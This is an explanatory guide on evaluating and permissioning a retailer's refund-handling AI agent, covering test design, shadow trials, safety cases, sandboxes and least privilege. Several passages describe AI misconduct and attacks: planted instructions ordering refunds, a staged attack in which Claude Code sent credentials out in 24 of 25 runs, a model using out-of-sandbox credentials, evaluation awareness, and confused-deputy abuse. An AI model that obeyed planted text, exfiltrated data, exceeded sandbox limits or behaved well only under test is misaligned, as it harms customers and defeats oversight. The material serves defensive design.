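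In a second case, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company, to see whether staff could use it to get information they had no right to. Knovel used seven accounts and four business areas, for a total of 28 combinations. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions. For example, a tester cleared only for property might ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts, because an evasive reply can still reveal the figure. IMDA describes the method but not how much the agent leaked. The retailer could use this design for its own test, with one customer asking about another's order.

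### Building a test set for refunds

A test set is a collection of cases with known right answers. The retailer has years of old refunds, and a random sample of them would show how the agent does on typical work, but it could easily miss the cases where mistakes are expensive. If only 50 of the year's 50,000 refunds involve a $4,000 payment, a random sample of 500 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. The retailer has to add such cases deliberately, along with requests that customers rarely or never make but that would do serious harm if the agent granted them.

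| Kind of case | Number | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | A shirt in the wrong size, returned after a week | The right amount goes to the original card |
| At the edge of a rule | 100 | A return on day 30 of a 30-day window, and the same one on day 31 | The agent pays the first and refuses the second |
| Rare and costly | 50 | A $4,000 television that the customer says never arrived | The agent sends the case to a clerk |
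| Forbidden request | 25 | A customer asks where another customer lives | The agent refuses and does not open the other file |
| Planted instruction | 25 | A complaint contains a line "from the store manager" ordering extra refunds | The agent handles the complaint and ignores the line |

The edge cases follow a method from Tuan and Sanyal's *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (June 2026), which proposes a way to test and certify agents in regulated industries. For each rule the agent must follow, the method generates at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should catch a violation. If the rule contains a number, the method adds cases just above and just below it. A retailer could build much of its test set by applying this method to each line of its returns policy.

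The set contains far more unusual cases than the real work does, so the overall score doesn't estimate the agent's error rate in use. The retailer has to weight each group by how often it occurs. If the agent got 1% of ordinary cases and 20% of the costly ones wrong, it would make about 500 ordinary errors a year, which would cost $10,000 at $20 each, and 10 costly errors, which would cost $40,000.

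IMDA also advises running each test several times, since the same agent can respond differently to the same input. If the agent mishandles a certain complaint one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of exposing the problem, five runs about 67%, and ten runs about 89%. Repeating one complaint doesn't show how the agent handles others, so the retailer should also reword complaints and change irrelevant details. The right pass mark depends on who is sending the message, because an honest customer usually complains once but an attacker can keep trying. If a planted instruction works 2% of the time, someone who sends 100 of them has an 87% chance of at least one success.

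At five runs per case, the retailer would have 2,500 results to grade. A clerk who spent two minutes on each would need about 83 hours. Ordinary software can do much of the grading if the retailer checks the changes the agent made instead of the text it wrote. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated workplace, does this by computing from the organisation's records and rules how each record should look after a business task, then comparing that with the actual records. For refunds, the retailer would run the agent against a copy of its order and payment systems that moves no real money, then check that the right payments appear in the copy and nothing else has changed.

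The final records can look right even if the agent did something wrong along the way, such as opening three other customers' files before paying the correct refund. IMDA therefore wants organisations to test the whole workflow, including whether the agent calls the right tools with the right permissions and in the right order, and whether it asks for approval when it should. It suggests fixed checks for tool calls, with people or language models judging the free text. A test can also check whether an agent holds back an answer it shouldn't give yet. In a task from *CoworkerBench* (2026), the agent plays a financial analyst with a board presentation due at 16:00. When someone presses it for an answer at 09:45, it fails a check if it replies "Most likely yes". The retailer's test might similarly fail an agent that promises a refund before looking at the order.

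Many disputes take several messages, so the retailer may need a language model to play the customer, which can introduce errors. If the simulated customer forgets that the parcel is supposed to be missing, for example, the agent may get a bad mark for a sensible reply. *CoworkerBench* compares how different benchmarks handle this. Some controls are built into the simulated environment, others are only instructions to the simulated person, and one benchmark regenerates any reply that fails a check. These controls can keep a simulated customer to its script, but they don't show that real customers would behave the same way.

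The retailer will probably use the first results to improve the agent's instructions, and after a few rounds the agent may do better on those 500 cases than on new ones. Keeping some cases back until the end, and never adjusting anything in response to them, avoids this problem, which also makes public benchmarks unreliable.

### Deciding real cases without acting on them

In a shadow trial, the agent receives live cases and records what it would do, while clerks continue to make the decisions. This lets the retailer test the agent on the real mix of complaints, in customers' own words. At 137 refunds a day, four weeks would produce about 3,800 comparisons between the agent's decisions and the clerks'.

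Someone has to settle the disagreements, because the clerks are not always right. If clerks get 2% of cases wrong and the agent gets 0.1% wrong, the trial will produce about 76 disagreements caused by clerks' mistakes and four caused by the agent's. A retailer that treated the clerks' decisions as correct would estimate the agent's error rate at about 20 times its true value. The comparison also misses cases where both make the same mistake.

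Tuan and Sanyal ran a shadow trial at a Vietnamese bank with an agent that screened new customers for money laundering. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulated test then showed that a misconfigured rule had caused the misses by dropping the accents from Vietnamese names. The sample is too small to estimate the agent's error rate well, but the trial illustrates why the retailer should test the system it will actually use, since a benchmark of the underlying model would not have exposed the faulty rule.

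A shadow trial can't show how customers would respond to the agent, because they never see its replies. The retailer also learns little about how fraudsters would adapt, since they have little reason to change tactics for an agent that cannot pay them. The trial also requires some access, because the agent must read real orders and complaints. The retailer should therefore decide before the trial starts what the agent may read, and should send it only the order under discussion.

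### When a model suspects a test

An agent that misreads a returns policy in a test will probably misread it in use. Tests predict conduct less reliably, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this suspicion "evaluation awareness".

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Some of that drop may well be a real improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute,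 a government body, tested a pre-release version and found that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Those figures come from different tests, so the 96% can't tell anyone how much of the 3.1% to believe. A model that considers the possibility of a test has not necessarily concluded that it is in one, or changed its behaviour as a result. The difficulty is that a good result is compatible with two explanations. The model may behave well generally, or it may behave well when it suspects a test. The rate of misconduct in use depends on both situations:

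**misconduct in use = (share of cases with suspicion × rate with suspicion) + (share without × rate without)**

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't (these numbers are invented). If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, it will misbehave in about 1.4% of all test cases. If it is suspicious in only 10% of real cases, the rate in use will be 9.1%, nearly seven times as high. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the rate in use will match the rate in testing.

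A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. Mythos 5's 39% is evidence that the model would go out of bounds in at least some settings, whether or not it suspected a test. Some doubt remains, because a model might overstep in a test but not with a real company's files.

Testers can compare how a model behaves when it mentions a possible test with how it behaves when it doesn't. But if it mentions one in 96% of cases, a test of 1,000 cases would leave only 40 in which it doesn't, too few to detect rare misconduct. A model also may not mention everything that influences it. Developers can examine a model's internal workings for signs that it suspects a test, but a retailer usually cannot.

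More realistic tests also help, and the retailer has an advantage over a developer because it can use real complaints with the personal details replaced, a faithful copy of its order system, and planted instructions scattered thinly among ordinary messages. Shadow trials are more realistic still, because the agent sees exactly what it would see in use. None of this proves that the model doesn't suspect a test, and a more capable model may notice differences that the testers overlooked.

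A model that treats every situation as a possible test might behave well everywhere for a while, but only as long as it can't tell tests from real use. The next version might be able to tell them apart, so it would be unwise to give an agent more access on this basis.

All this matters less while the payment software sends money only to the original card. If the agent can pay new accounts, the retailer relies much more on the agent's conduct, and a low rate of misconduct in tests is not enough.

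### Safety cases

By this point the retailer has several kinds of evidence, each with gaps. A safety case is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Feng and colleagues list its parts as the objectives a system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases for its models. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

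The retailer could write a short one. It might claim that, for the next three months, letting the agent pay plain returns will cost less than $1,000 in wrong payments and won't reveal one customer's details to another. The claim would cover about 7,500 refunds. If the agent gets at most one in 200 wrong, at $20 each, the errors will cost up to about $750. The ordinary cases in the test set and the shadow trial would support the error rate, and an engineer's attempts to break the payment rules would support the claim that no single error can be large.

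The privacy half of the claim is much weaker because it rests on 25 forbidden requests, which can hardly establish that the agent will never reveal an address. Writing the argument down makes this weakness easy to see. The retailer can then restrict the agent to one order at a time, so that the claim no longer depends on the agent withholding addresses. The retailer also has to state the argument's assumptions, including that the supplier will not replace the model during the three months.

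A safety case can still be an argument for something its writer had already decided to do. The manager who wants the savings will tend to find the evidence sufficient. The retailer could give the draft to someone who doesn't benefit from the launch and ask them for the most plausible way the claim could turn out false.

### Certificates and stricter tests for more autonomy

A small retailer might prefer to have someone else gather this evidence. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would specify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an argument, modelled on a safety case, that it behaves at that level and no higher. The body would then run private tests, which the developer could not train for, and either issue the certificate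 or ask for changes. A new tool or environment would require a renewal, although a minor change might get a quicker review.

To find the right level of human involvement, they suggest running the agent alone first, then adding human help until it meets a chosen standard. If the retailer requires 99% accuracy, and the refund agent gets 97% of cases right alone and 99.5% right when a clerk approves its decisions, the agent is ready to work with a clerk but not on its own.

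Tuan and Sanyal's certificate records what an agent may do, which subjects it may deal with, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply and how independently it may act. There are four levels of independence, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that reports after it has acted. Higher levels require more test cases and a higher pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal adopt this as a design rule and don't derive it from data, but some arithmetic supports it. If a clerk catches 80% of the mistakes in an agent's suggestions, an agent that is wrong 1% of the time will cause harm in 0.2% of cases. Without the clerk, the agent would have to be right 99.8% of the time to do as well.

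In this system, an agent that passes at least 95% of its tests gets approval, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's authorisation, and one below 80% cannot go live. The certificate expires after a set time, and any change to the agent's code, its model or the rules behind the tests invalidates it immediately.

A single pass mark is a serious weakness. In the retailer's set of 500, an agent that obeyed every one of the 25 planted instructions and got everything else right would score exactly 95% and win approval. The retailer should set a separate pass mark for each kind of case, so that good results on shirt sizes can't make up for a failure that gives away money.

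The proposal is also far from ready for use. Tuan and Sanyal describe the 95% and 80% marks as illustrative, because nobody has compared them with incident rates after deployment. No agent in their pilot reached 95%. They would require tests to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but their best method covered only 48.3% of a checklist of 125 requirements. That was better than the 33.1% they got by combining invented user types with standard situations, but not significantly better than asking a language model for test cases.

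Certificates have another problem that better tests would not fix. To be informative about refunds, a certificate has to cover a particular agent with particular tools under a particular returns policy, which makes it of little use to a shop with different tools and a different policy. A supplier's general certificate would be easier to share, but each shop would still have to test its own tools and policy.

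### Who checks the checker?

Any of these tests could be flawed, including published benchmarks. Epoch reviews other groups' benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart report that of the eight in its latest reviews, Epoch verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

Another problem is that a language model used as a judge can favour its own work. Epoch found in its November tests that models preferred their own output to better work by people. In their main experiment, Tuan and Sanyal used the same Claude model to write test cases and to judge them, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured its own. They repeated the experiment with two other models as writers but kept the same judge. One of the two researchers designed both the rules behind the tests and the checklist for grading them, and founded the company whose platform the study evaluates.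 They disclose all of this and report results that went against their method, but independent replication would do more than disclosure to support their findings.

Feng and colleagues would allow government agencies, non-profit groups or companies to issue certificates, but these outside certifiers would have interests too. A company that depends on fees from developers has a reason to be lenient, and a public agency may lack the staff to test every agent properly. Keeping tests private makes them harder to train for but also harder for a buyer to inspect.

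Tuan and Sanyal tried a useful way of checking their tests. They planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong threshold or a missing regulation, and counted how many their test cases exposed. In the main experiment, the four methods of writing tests caught between 40% and 57% of the faults. Their own method was at the bottom of that range, though the differences between methods were not significant. An agent could therefore pass such a test despite having a serious fault that the test missed.

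The retailer can do the same in an afternoon by changing the returns window in the agent's instructions from 30 days to 60, or removing the line about sending expensive claims to a clerk, and then rerunning the test set. If the score barely changes, the test set needs more work. The retailer could also have a clerk regrade 100 of the results that an AI judge marked as passes, since a wrongly passed case may go unnoticed until the agent is handling real money, whereas someone can investigate a wrongly failed one in a few minutes.

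## Setting the first permissions

Once the refund agent has passed its tests on plain returns, the retailer can connect it to live systems. The agent should start with no access and be given only what plain returns require, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. A clerk's login would open every customer's file. Launching with one and removing the excess access later would be quicker, but the removal is easy to put off because nobody notices access that an agent has never used.

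### An identity and an owner

The agent needs its own account. If it borrows a clerk's, the log will show the clerk's name beside refunds that the agent issued, and the retailer can't suspend the agent without locking out the clerk. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and tying that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A named person is the safest choice for refunds, because members of a department can each assume that a colleague is dealing with a problem. The retailer picks its head of customer service, with a deputy to cover holidays.

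IMDA also wants organisations to keep a central list of their agents and what each may do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise regularly comparing such a list with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Otherwise a test copy of the refund agent that someone forgot to switch off in March could still have a working payment key in June.

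### Data and tools for one job

To decide on a simple return, the agent needs a record of what the customer bought, the price paid, the delivery date and whether the item has come back. It doesn't need the customer's name, address or card number, so the order system can leave those fields out. When the agent submits an order number and an amount, the payment software can look up the card.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, goes further with the agent that runs its monthly payroll. According to IMDA's case study, salaries and bank details stay inside a secure hardware enclave, and the agent receives only reference numbers and general reasons why an entry needs attention. An attacker who took over the agent would find no salaries in its memory. The retailer can't separate its data as cleanly, because customers put their names and addresses in their complaints.

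The same reasoning applies to tools. IMDA notes that a coding assistant with up-to-date software documentation may not need to search the web. The refund agent doesn't need web search or a general email account, and either one would give an attacker who plants an instruction another way to send data out.

Permission to read should come before permission to write. During the shadow trial, the agent only had to read. At launch, it will also be able to issue a refund on the open order, write a note on the ticket and reply to the customer. If the agent misreads an order, someone can read it again, but once it issues a wrong refund, the money has left the account. Anthropic makes a similar point that a company can deploy an agent that only reads a database far more broadly than one that can change live records. Reading still carries a risk, so the agent should continue to get only one order at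 a time, as in the trial.

### Limits on amount and time

The $10,000 daily cap was meant for all the retailer's refunds. Plain returns come to about 82 a day, so a cap of $5,000 allows an average refund of $61. The retailer also limits the agent to $200 per refund and 20 refunds an hour. Someone who found a reliable way to fool the agent could take $5,000 in 75 minutes, but nothing more until the next day. In the week after Christmas, honest customers may use up the cap by lunchtime. Any refunds after that should wait for a clerk, because a cap that rose automatically with demand would also let a thief take more.

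Terminal 3 can set a tighter cap. Before each payroll run, its human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The hardware blocks and logs anything outside those terms. This works well for payroll because the company knows roughly what it will pay, whereas refunds vary more from day to day.

Time limits reduce the value of stolen access. Suppose the agent used one payment key for its first three months. A thief who copied the key on the first day could take $5,000 a day for 90 days, or $450,000, if nobody noticed. Now suppose the retailer's software instead issues a new token, a string of characters that proves permission, for each case. If each token is valid for one order and expires after ten minutes, a stolen one is worth at most $200. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials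 of this kind, which expire when the job is complete. The retailer still has to protect the service that issues the tokens, because a thief who controlled it could create as many tokens as the caps allowed.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

In a staged attack in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 runs. Safeguards that look for planted instructions didn't help, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defence was to restrict the agent's environment, which could have kept the credentials out of its reach and blocked the transmission.

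The refund agent's model should therefore never handle a key. It writes a request with an order number and an amount, and the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, attaches the token. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock also recommends binding each token to a second secret that only the harness holds, so that a thief who copied the token alone could not use it.

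### The permission sheet

The retailer can now write all of this down in a sheet that covers only plain returns. The last column, which shows what enforces each line, matters most because the retailer can't rely on a line that nothing enforces.

| Item | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One account for this agent, which no person or other agent uses | Identity system |
| Owner | Head of customer service; a named deputy during absences | Company's list of agents |
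| Task | Returns within 30 days where nobody disputes the facts | The agent's judgement, backed by the limits below |
| Who may ask | A customer logged in to the account that placed the order, or a clerk within the clerk's own limits | Ticket system |
| May read | The open complaint, the returns policy, and the order's items, prices, dates and return status | Order system, which releases one order per case without name, address or card number |
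| May write | A refund on the open order, a note on its ticket, and a reply to the customer | Payment and ticket systems |
| May not touch | Other orders, the customer database, prices, the returns policy, the log, or its own permissions | No tool or connection exists for these |
| Recipient | The original card | Payment software, which accepts no other card number |
| Amount | $200 per refund, never more than the customer paid, and $5,000 a day in total | Payment software |
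| Pace | 20 refunds an hour | Payment software |
| Session | One case; the token expires after ten minutes or when the case closes | Identity system |
| Credentials | Held by the harness and never shown to the model | Harness |
| Network | Only the named functions of the order, ticket and payment systems | Network filter and harness |
| Other agents | The agent may not create, call or instruct any | No tool exists for this |
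| Anything outside these limits | Goes to a clerk | Harness, which refuses by default |
| Log | Every request, including refused ones, and the person behind it | Separate log that the agent can't edit |
| Expiry | Three months, or sooner if the model, tools or returns policy change | Identity system |

Under the permissions on this sheet, the kettle complaint that tells the agent to refund ten other orders to a new card would have very little effect. The agent can't open the other orders, and its payment request has no field for a card number. At worst, it refunds the kettle when it shouldn't.

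The weakest line in the permissions is the one that defines the task, because the software can't check whether a customer's account of a return is honest. A persuasive liar might get the agent to treat a disputed case as a plain one. The retailer could reduce this risk by having the payment software refuse any refund until the warehouse has scanned the parcel. Customers would wait longer for their money, but the agent would no longer have to rely on their claim that a parcel was on its way.

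### Why a rule is stronger than an instruction

The retailer could write "refund only to the original card" in the agent's instructions instead of building the rule into the payment software. In ordinary use, the two would probably give the same results. But someone trying to get around the rule could plant an instruction that the agent follows instead of the retailer's, whereas a planted instruction can't change the payment software.

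Anthropic reports that in a test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt each one. If 1,000 people each made 100 such attempts, 50 to 60 of them would succeed. The payment software's card rule, by contrast, gives the same result no matter how many times someone tries.

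However, software can only enforce what it can check. It can compare an amount with a price, but it can't decide whether a scratched lamp counts as damaged. The retailer still needs instructions for questions of judgement, and rules to limit the cost when the agent's judgement is wrong.

Enforced rules also have bugs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported flaws in Claude Code, three of which let code in a downloaded project run before the user agreed to trust the project. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up across its products, while components it built itself failed. A retailer should therefore use its payment company's existing limits where it can, before writing its own.

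### Why one check at the start is not enough

A system that checks the agent's permissions only when the agent starts will keep relying on the result after circumstances change. Suppose the agent opens a case at 9:00, the fraud team freezes the order at 9:03, and the agent asks to pay at 9:05. The payment software will refuse if it checks again, but will send the money if it relies on the 9:00 check. Some limits, such as a daily total of $5,000, can't be enforced with a single check at the start, because nobody knows at 9:00 whether a refund at 9:05 will exceed the limit.

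Outdated permissions also help attackers. In the Australian Signals Directorate's customer-support scenario, the agent could still call sensitive account functions after an attacker took over its scheduling component, because the system relied on an approval stored at start-up and never checked again.

Silverlock would check each action against the agent's identity, its task and what it has already read. In one of his examples, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with the company's ledgers, and may at first contact the processor's support desk. The report counts as protected data, so when it arrives, the software withdraws that permission before the agent sees the contents. The agent later tries to follow an instruction, planted in a ledger entry, to attach the full account history to a support case, and the software blocks the attempt. A check made only at the start of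 the task would have let the data out, because the agent still had permission to contact support then.

This worked example does not test the design, which has two drawbacks. An agent that has lost a route can't get it back during the same task, even for a good reason, and it has to stop if the checking service fails. Stopping would be serious for an agent that runs a power station, but for one that handles refunds it means a longer queue for the clerks.

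### How someone can borrow an agent's authority

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something that the person behind the request has no right to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that manages purchasing. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The tool can't approve payments, so the attacker uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments. These actions trigger no alerts and appear in the log as a trusted agent's normal work.

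Security researchers call the agent in such a case a "confused deputy". The payment system confirms that the agent may approve payments, but no system checks whether whoever made the request may do so. The agencies invented the scenario, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the weakness doesn't depend on an unusual failure by the model. In their simpler example, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to apply one and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the insider isn't in the group with authority over them.

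The same thing could happen with refunds. Suppose a trainee clerk may approve refunds of up to $50. If the trainee can tell the agent to pay and the payment software checks only the agent's limit, the trainee can now approve $200. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more permission than they have themselves. In practice, the software should allow only what appears on every relevant list:

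**allowed request = what the task needs ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the person behind the request may do**

The symbol ∩ means "only what both sides have in common", so the trainee's limit stays at $50.

Customers complicate this formula, because no customer has the authority to issue a refund. The agent therefore acts in two capacities. It looks up the order on the customer's behalf, so it may open only orders that the customer could open. It pays the refund on the retailer's behalf, under authority from the head of customer service, whose own limit must be at least $200. IMDA advises recording the capacity in which an agent acts. In the purchasing scenario, a log that also recorded the source of each request would have given investigators a starting point.

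### Three ways to contain an agent

Permissions also depend on where the agent runs. Anthropic uses three arrangements, each for a different product. One is a container, an isolated space for running programs on a shared computer. Another is a sandbox, which restricts what a program may do on the computer where it runs. The third is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

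| | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Sandbox on the user's machine | Virtual machine on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | claude.ai, when it runs code | Claude Code | Claude Cowork, for general office work |
| What the agent can reach | Files that exist only for that session | Files it may read, a project folder it may change, and no network by default | A folder the user selects, plus any connections the user adds |
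| What the boundary protects | The user's computer, Anthropic's systems and other customers | Files outside the project from changes, and data from leaving over the network | The rest of the computer, including stored passwords |
| Cost | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files | Little delay | A whole virtual machine has to start, and company security software can't see inside |
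| Reliance on the user | Very little | High; the user has to understand technical commands | Lower; the user chooses the folder and connections |

Claude Code originally let the agent read files but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, users began to pay less attention. After Anthropic added a sandbox, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't reach outside it. The figure doesn't measure harm or show that users judged the remaining prompts any better, although they had more time for each.

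Programmers can often tell what a command will do, but Anthropic didn't expect office workers to. It therefore ran Cowork in a virtual machine, a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on the user approving exceptions. When the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and left only code execution inside. The virtual machine also doesn't protect files in the folder the user selects, so a user who selects a folder with ten years of tax returns gives the agent access to all of them. Cowork can, however, make a folder read-only or prevent deletion.

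The server container suits the refund agent best. The agent needs no files from a clerk's computer and no memory of earlier cases, so the container's main drawbacks hardly matter. Running the agent on a clerk's desktop would add risk and make the clerk responsible for judging technical requests.

### What an approved address allows

A common way to restrict an agent's network access is to list the addresses it may contact. Anthropic learned from an outside report that such a list can allow much more than intended. Cowork had to be able to reach one of Anthropic's own services, which also accepted file uploads to any customer's account. Hidden instructions in a file could therefore make the agent send a user's documents to someone else's account through an approved address. The data got out even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic now treats approval of an address as permission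 to use every function available there, and it changed Cowork to accept only requests tied to the user's own session.

The retailer's payment company might use the same address for refunds, payments to new accounts and downloads of customer records. Approving that address for refunds would also give the AI system access to the other two functions. The permission sheet therefore lists functions rather than addresses, and the retailer should ask the payment company for a key that can only issue refunds.

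### Agents from other suppliers

Many companies will get agents without building any, because suppliers add them to products the companies already use. The pharmaceutical company MSD confines such agents to the products they came with by default. According to IMDA's case study, a supplier will have tested its agent within its own system, but may not have tested every action that reaches into another company's system. The retailer could let the agent in its helpdesk software sort and summarise tickets there without connecting it to the payment system.

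This default is easy to set up and explain, but it blocks much of what makes agents useful, since even a simple refund involves the ticket, order and payment systems. A company will need exceptions, and each should get its own permission sheet. IMDA suggests asking suppliers for keys with limited permissions, a separate identity for each agent and logs of what it does. If a supplier can't provide these, the company can choose another product or give the agent less sensitive work.

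Approval can also go out of date. Anthropic points out that a company can inspect a tool installed on its own computers and keep using the version it inspected, whereas a supplier can change an online tool at any time. Anthropic recommends trying unreviewed tools on fake data first.

### The Spanish data protection authority's advice

*Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a ten-point guide for individuals from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), advises them to grant access, but not "cheques en blanco" (blank cheques). Users should let an agent read, but not change or delete anything unless they agree, and should connect one folder or calendar instead of a whole account. If the service doesn't allow such limits, they should consider whether the task is worth connecting it at all. They should type passwords and card numbers into a secure form, never into the conversation, and regularly disconnect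 what they don't use. The guide adds that accepting every permission out of tiredness is not the same as being in control. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) highlighted the authority's advice against permanent authorisations.

Hennis (2026) reports in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* that the guide tells employees to use only assistants their organisation has authorised, and never to connect work email to a personal AI account. The guide also advises against tasks that combine untrusted material, private data and the power to act. The refund agent's job combines all three, because it reads strangers' complaints, sees their orders and pays them. The agent can't do this job without all three, but the retailer can limit it to seeing one order and refunding one card.

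AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is a longer and more technical document for organisations. Its measures include managing agents' identities and privileges, approving services in advance, separating agents' memories and running agents in sandboxes. AEPD warns that both irrational rejection and uncritical acceptance of agents can do harm. It is more open to agents than the Five Eyes agencies, which advise keeping them away from sensitive tasks, but the practical measures overlap a good deal.

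### Passing permissions to other agents

The permission sheet forbids the refund agent from using other agents. The retailer might later want to relax this rule, for instance to have a translation agent handle complaints in Polish. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes rules for such cases.

One proposal is to set permissions according to the stakes. For routine work that is easy to reverse, an agent could hold standing permissions, based on evidence such as membership of an organisation, a current safety certificate or a high enough reputation score. For high-stakes work, it would get access only when needed and for as long as the task lasts, with a person's approval where appropriate.

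Standing permissions save effort, but the stakes depend on everything an agent could do with the permission before it ends. A single $60 refund matters little, but a standing right to issue refunds could cost the retailer $450,000 in three months. A standing right to read the returns policy is harmless. Reputation scores can also mislead, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent can build up a good score by accepting only easy tasks.

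Under one proposal, an agent that passes work to another would pass on only the permissions the smaller job requires. For example, an agent handling a complaint about an order would give a translation agent the text of the complaint, but no access to the order or the payment tool. If the translation agent called a third agent, it could give that agent no more access than it had itself. A separate set of permissions would govern what each agent may pass on, because an agent that is good at its own job may be a poor judge of other agents. It might have to consult an outside checker before passing on any access.

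Copies of an agent have to share one spending cap. If the refund agent split its work among five copies of itself and gave each its own $5,000 daily cap, no copy would have more authority than the original, but together they could pay out $25,000 a day.

Narrow permissions don't make an agent's output reliable. A translation agent might follow an instruction planted in a complaint and tell the refund agent that a manager has approved the refund. Anthropic warns that a system may trust such output more than the original message because it came from an internal agent. The refund agent should trust a translated complaint no more than the original.

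### What already exists

Tomašev and colleagues describe a framework they haven't built, but some of the necessary parts are available. Silverlock lists published standards for exchanging a broad token for a narrower one and for binding a token to a key. According to Tomašev and colleagues, a payment protocol called AP2 lets people sign a spending limit for an agent, but doesn't verify that the agent did the work properly. They also say that MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, gives agents access to all of a tool's functions and has no built-in way to limit them to reading. A company can still add that restriction in its own software. To fill this gap, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "delegation capability tokens", to which each agent in a chain could add restrictions. The tokens would build on existing designs, but the paper offers them only as an illustration.

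*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which tools, budgets and authority can only shrink when one agent calls another. In the paper's evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of events that broke a policy, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. It missed about one violation in 20, so a company would also want fixed limits such as the payment cap.

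| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Narrower tokens, and tokens bound to a key | Published standards |
| Signed spending limits for agents | Existing protocol |
| Containers, sandboxes and virtual machines for agents | In use in Anthropic's products |
| Authority that only shrinks from one agent to the next | Research system |
| Delegation capability tokens | Proposed |
| Standing permissions based on agents' reputation scores | Proposed |
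| Closing routes after an agent reads protected data | Proposed as part of Silverlock's design |
| One agent serving people with different permissions | Unsolved |

The unsolved problem arises when people share an agent. In Silverlock's example, Alice may see revenue figures but Bob may not. If the agent uses those figures to summarise a discussion and Bob later asks about the discussion, any answer could reveal them. Limiting the agent to what both may see would make it less useful to Alice. Silverlock cites a test of simulated office work in which agents violated privacy in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. Silverlock knows of no widely used system that solves the problem end to end.

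Cloudflare sells the kind of network services that Silverlock's design relies on, so this admission is more credible than the parts of the design that Cloudflare could sell. The retailer would face the problem if clerks and customers talked to the agent in the same session. For example, a clerk might add a note that a customer is under investigation for fraud, and the customer might then ask why the refund is taking so long. Until someone finds a better solution, the retailer can give clerks and customers separate sessions and keep the fraud team's notes out of any session a customer can reach.

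## Choosing which actions need approval

Any case outside the permission sheet's limits goes to a clerk, who has to work through it from the beginning. For many of these cases, the agent could gather the facts and propose a decision, so that the clerk only has to approve or reject it. If refunds divide as Dayos's tickets did, about 15,000 a year would need this kind of approval, or 58 every working day. The retailer has to decide which cases belong in that queue, what the clerk should see, and whether software could approve some of them.

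### Which actions to stop for

IMDA suggests requiring a person's approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision about someone's healthcare. It also lists actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending messages and making payments, and unusual behaviour, such as a delivery agent choosing a route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own limits, for instance on the price of a purchase.

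Every refund is a payment, so applying this list literally would send all 50,000 to a clerk. The retailer can narrow it down by comparing the cost of a review with the loss the review is likely to prevent. At $25 an hour, two minutes of a clerk's time costs about 83 cents, so a review is worthwhile if:

**chance of a harmful error × share of errors the clerk catches × cost of an error > $0.83**

Suppose the clerk catches 80% of errors. If the agent gets 1 in 1,000 plain returns wrong, reviewing them makes sense only where an error would cost more than about $1,040. If it gets 1 in 20 disputed claims wrong, that threshold drops to about $21. A single dollar limit for all refunds would therefore send the clerk too many plain returns or too few disputed claims.

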